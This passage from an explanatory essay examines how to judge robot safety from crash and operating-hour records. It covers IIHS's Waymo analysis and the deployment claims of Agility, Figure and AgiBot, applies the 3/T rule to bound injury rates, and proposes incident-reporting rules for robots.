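Before comparing anything, IIHS researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, then excluded about a quarter of the reported crashes for reasons such as a human driving the car at the time. That left 736 crashes across several companies, and they judged only 22% of these serious enough for a reasonable person to have called the police. For example, they classed a crash as unlikely to reach a police record if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. Different judgements would have changed the 68% figure, perhaps noticeably, because Waymo's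 rate was based on 64 driverless crashes.

IIHS has some connection to Waymo, which quotes the institute's chief research officer on its website under the heading of research partners. The institute's president considers the federal reporting system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving vehicles from Cruise and 10 involving vehicles from Zoox, two other driverless-car companies, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate for either. Waymo was the only company in the study that had provided its driverless mileage, and it did so voluntarily.

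### What a robot maker would need

Waymo's comparison requires a known set of places, a human benchmark for those places, crash reports that the company can't choose to leave out, and mileage. The operational design domain makes much of this possible by limiting the cars to particular areas and mostly to surface streets, so analysts can select human driving on similar roads.

Home robots have no human injury rate to be compared with, though a maker could try to estimate one by dividing household injuries by the time people spend on housework, using hospital records and surveys. But careless cooks mostly burn themselves, whereas a robot would burn someone else. Hospital records also cover only the more serious injuries, and the robot may do more ironing and less frying than the people surveyed. A rough injury rate for carrying hot food would be more useful than a precise one for housework,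 because the maker could compare it with the robot's record on the same task.

The maker would also have to log how long its robots spent on each task, which software they ran and whether a remote operator was in control. None of this is technically difficult. Without these logs, an outside researcher would have even less data than IIHS had for Cruise.

### Digit's 65,000 hours

When Agility Robotics launched Digit 5 in September 2026, it said the robot drew on more than 65,000 hours of operation and commercial deployments. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* links the hours to deployment commitments at nine customer facilities. GeekWire calls them hours of real-world operation "overall", so it is unclear whether every hour came from paid work on a customer's site.

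Agility's financial filing gives other reasons to be cautious about the commercial record. Nexithon Technologies examined the filing and found nine committed facilities, but only three robots at the flagship customer and one customer-confirmed deployment. Agility reported revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026. The hours are still plausible, since five robots working two eight-hour shifts a day, five days a week, would accumulate about 62,000 hours in three years.

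Agility's statement that Digit has operated "safely and reliably" does not include an injury count. Even if Digit had injured no one in 65,000 hours, the 3/*T* rule would put the upper bound on its injury rate at about one per 22,000 hours. Ten thousand household robots working two hours a day could injure almost one person a day and still be consistent with that record.

Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* confirms that even that limit applies only to work behind barriers. A robot that cannot detect people could have the same injury record if everyone stayed on the other side of them.

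Digit's record is more informative about mistakes with loads. According to Agility, Digit 4 moved more than 100,000 bins at one warehouse run by GXO, a logistics company, with an accuracy of about 98%. If the robot dropped or misplaced the other 2%, that is about 2,000 bins. These mistakes are mostly a nuisance when the robot works behind a barrier, but on a shared floor a bin could fall on a worker. Agility should therefore find out what happened in those cases before it relies on the total hours.

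### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure, another US maker of humanoid robots, is clearer about what it set out to measure. Its *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02 robots ran for more than 1,250 hours. The robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots accounted for those hours.

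Figure wanted all three parts placed correctly in more than 99% of cycles on each shift, and it wanted no interventions, meaning that no one had to pause or reset the robot. These are sensible measures, but Figure published the targets without the results. The robots loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about 30,000 sets of three, so they could have met the accuracy target while getting about 300 sets wrong. Figure says hardware failures were minimal and that the forearm failed most often, but it gives no number for failures, interventions or injuries.

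BMW Group confirms that a Figure 02 robot supported production of more than 30,000 cars. This confirmation is useful because Figure's public claims have sometimes exceeded what its robots were doing in the plant. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, spoke of a "fleet" doing work for BMW from start to finish. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until sometime in March, a Figure robot had only practiced there during off-hours. A single robot then began doing one limited job in live production.

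If the robots hurt nobody in 1,250 hours, the upper limit on the injury rate is one per 417 hours. Most of that evidence concerns a robot that Figure has since begun to retire. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the next model, Figure 03, starting a different job, parts sequencing, at the same plant. Figure made good use of the earlier deployment by redesigning the wrist electronics in response to the forearm failures, but hours logged on the old robot can't establish how reliable the new wrist is.

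### Two hundred hours of packages

In May 2026, Figure livestreamed three Figure 03 robots sorting packages. They had to find each package's barcode and place the package barcode-down on a conveyor belt. The company had planned an eight-hour run but kept going. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that the robots sorted 249,560 packages in 200 hours without a hardware problem.

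That comes to one package every 2.9 seconds. OODAloop reports a pace of roughly three seconds per package, so apparently one robot sorted at a time while the others charged or waited. If so, the run produced about 200 robot-hours of sorting, not 600.

Adcock wrote of "zero failures" after the first day, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. OODAloop reports that the stream was to continue until a robot physically broke down, so a badly placed package would not have ended it. goargulaainews.web.app (2026), summarising a Business Insider report, mentions pauses and occasional errors, and says the run took place at Figure's own headquarters.

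Broadcasting the run was a good decision, since viewers could see the errors and Figure couldn't quietly discard a bad day. But 200 hours without a breakdown only limits the breakdown rate to at most one per 67 hours, or about one every three days of continuous work. The run provides almost no evidence about injuries, because the job gave the robots little opportunity to injure anyone.

### AgiBot's conflicting totals

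The Chinese company AgiBot has put its G2 robots on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology's factory in Nanchang, where they place tablets in testing fixtures, then sort them. In April, AgiBot (2026) reported more than 140 hours of cumulative operation, a success rate above 99% and less than 4% of time lost to downtime. The news agency AAP carried a version of the announcement that gives the success rate as above 99.9%. At AgiBot's top speed of 310 tablets an hour, the robots would handle about 43,000 tablets in 140 hours. A 99% success rate would allow up to about 430 failures and a 99.9% rate up to about 43, a difference that affects how many staff to keep nearby.

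An eight-hour run can't show which figure is right. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks without a mistake. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3/2,283, or about 0.13%, so the true success rate could be slightly below 99.9%.

AgiBot then livestreamed several robots at the factory for six days in June. AgiBot (2026) reported more than 64 hours of operation and 64,828 tasks, with a success rate of 99.99%. That implies about six failed tasks, or roughly one for every 2,700 of the 17,625 units the line produced during the run. People also worked on the line, so this setting is more relevant than Digit's for learning about contact with humans. AgiBot's announcement does not include a count of injuries, near misses or emergency stops.

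Accounts of how long the robots ran are hard to reconcile. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes the June run as continuous, 24 hours a day. Six full days would be 144 hours, more than twice the total AgiBot gave. In July, another company announcement, AAP's *AGIBOT Unveils Four New Products at WAIC 2026* (2026), put the line's cumulative total at more than 64 hours, although AgiBot had already claimed more than 140 in April. The July figure may refer only to the livestream. Also in July, LeiTech reported an announcement by AgiBot that eight robots had been running continuously for 105 days, which would be 20,160 robot-hours if they worked around the clock.

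The highest of these totals is 315 times the lowest, and the upper limit on any kind of harm would differ by the same factor. AgiBot could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing when each count started and ended, how many robots were working at each moment, and how long each robot was stopped or under human control.

The table applies the 3/*T* rule to each maker's own total, on the assumption that nobody was hurt. The makers' figures for task success and breakdowns don't show whether anyone was hurt.

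| Record | Hours | Upper limit on the injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 65,000 | 1 per 22,000 hours |
| Figure 02 at BMW | 1,250 | 1 per 417 hours |
| Figure 03 sorting packages | 200 | 1 per 67 hours |
| AgiBot G2, April total | 140 | 1 per 47 hours |
| AgiBot G2, June livestream | 64 | 1 per 21 hours |

None of these hours came from a home. Robot vacuum cleaners have worked in homes for more than twenty years, but they are light, stay on the floor and do one job, so even a complete record of their hours would provide little evidence about burns or poisoning. It would be more relevant to tripping, tangling and frightened pets.

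### Learning from single incidents

A single incident can reveal a hazard that successful operation never would. In 2015, The Guardian reported that a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea had sucked up the hair of a woman who was sleeping on the floor, and that paramedics had to free her. An engineer who assumed that people sleep in beds might never have written a test for this, though the test is easy to run with a wig once someone has thought of it. An owner could also have restricted the machine to empty rooms. A monitor on the brush motor might have stopped it once the hair began to wind around the brush, limiting the harm but not preventing it.

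Figure's former head of product safety alleged a more serious hazard in a lawsuit he filed against the company in November 2025. He alleged that Figure dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

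These are one side's claims in a dispute over a dismissal, so they are weak evidence about Figure's robots. But if a robot did damage a steel door in that way, engineers would know that it can hit dangerously hard, even though no one was hurt. They could test for this without predicting the malfunction, by driving the arm at its highest speed into a dummy head with a force sensor inside. A hard limit on joint speed and force would address the hazard most directly, and a barrier would keep people out of reach. A novelty monitor seems less promising because an arm can swing in a fraction of a second, far less time than CORE needed to process an image.

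Neither case shows how often such accidents happen. The hair entanglement might be the only one in a billion hours of vacuuming, or there might be thousands more that nobody reported to a newspaper. Dramatic injuries are also more likely to make the news. Engineers can add a test or a restriction in response to a case, but they can't tell which hazard is most common by counting news stories.

With systematic reports, investigators can begin to see patterns. Front-to-rear collisions made up 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes. Waymo had 48% fewer of these than its human benchmark, but 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The totals don't show which vehicle hit the other, but investigators can use them to decide which reports to read first.

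General safety laws already require some reports about robots. US employers must report any work-related death to the workplace safety regulator within eight hours, and any work-related hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. US consumer law requires manufacturers to report defects that could create a substantial hazard. In the EU, the General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to notify authorities of accidents in which a product causes death or serious harm to health.

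These duties apply to a robot much as they do to a ladder or a toaster. A regulator should learn of a fractured skull through them, but is much less likely to learn of a near miss, such as a blanket that an owner removes from a heater in time. The duties also don't require the maker to publish its robots' operating hours.

A reporting rule for robots would need a threshold that excludes minor incidents. Until NHTSA changed its requirements in 2025, a driverless car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash, and IIHS had to sort such incidents from the serious ones by hand. A similarly broad rule for robots might require a report for every dropped spoon. A workable rule could cover any injury, fire or emergency stop near a person, and require makers to report the hours their robots worked in the same period. Without the hours, a regulator with 50 reports from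 one maker and 10 from another could not tell whose robots were safer.
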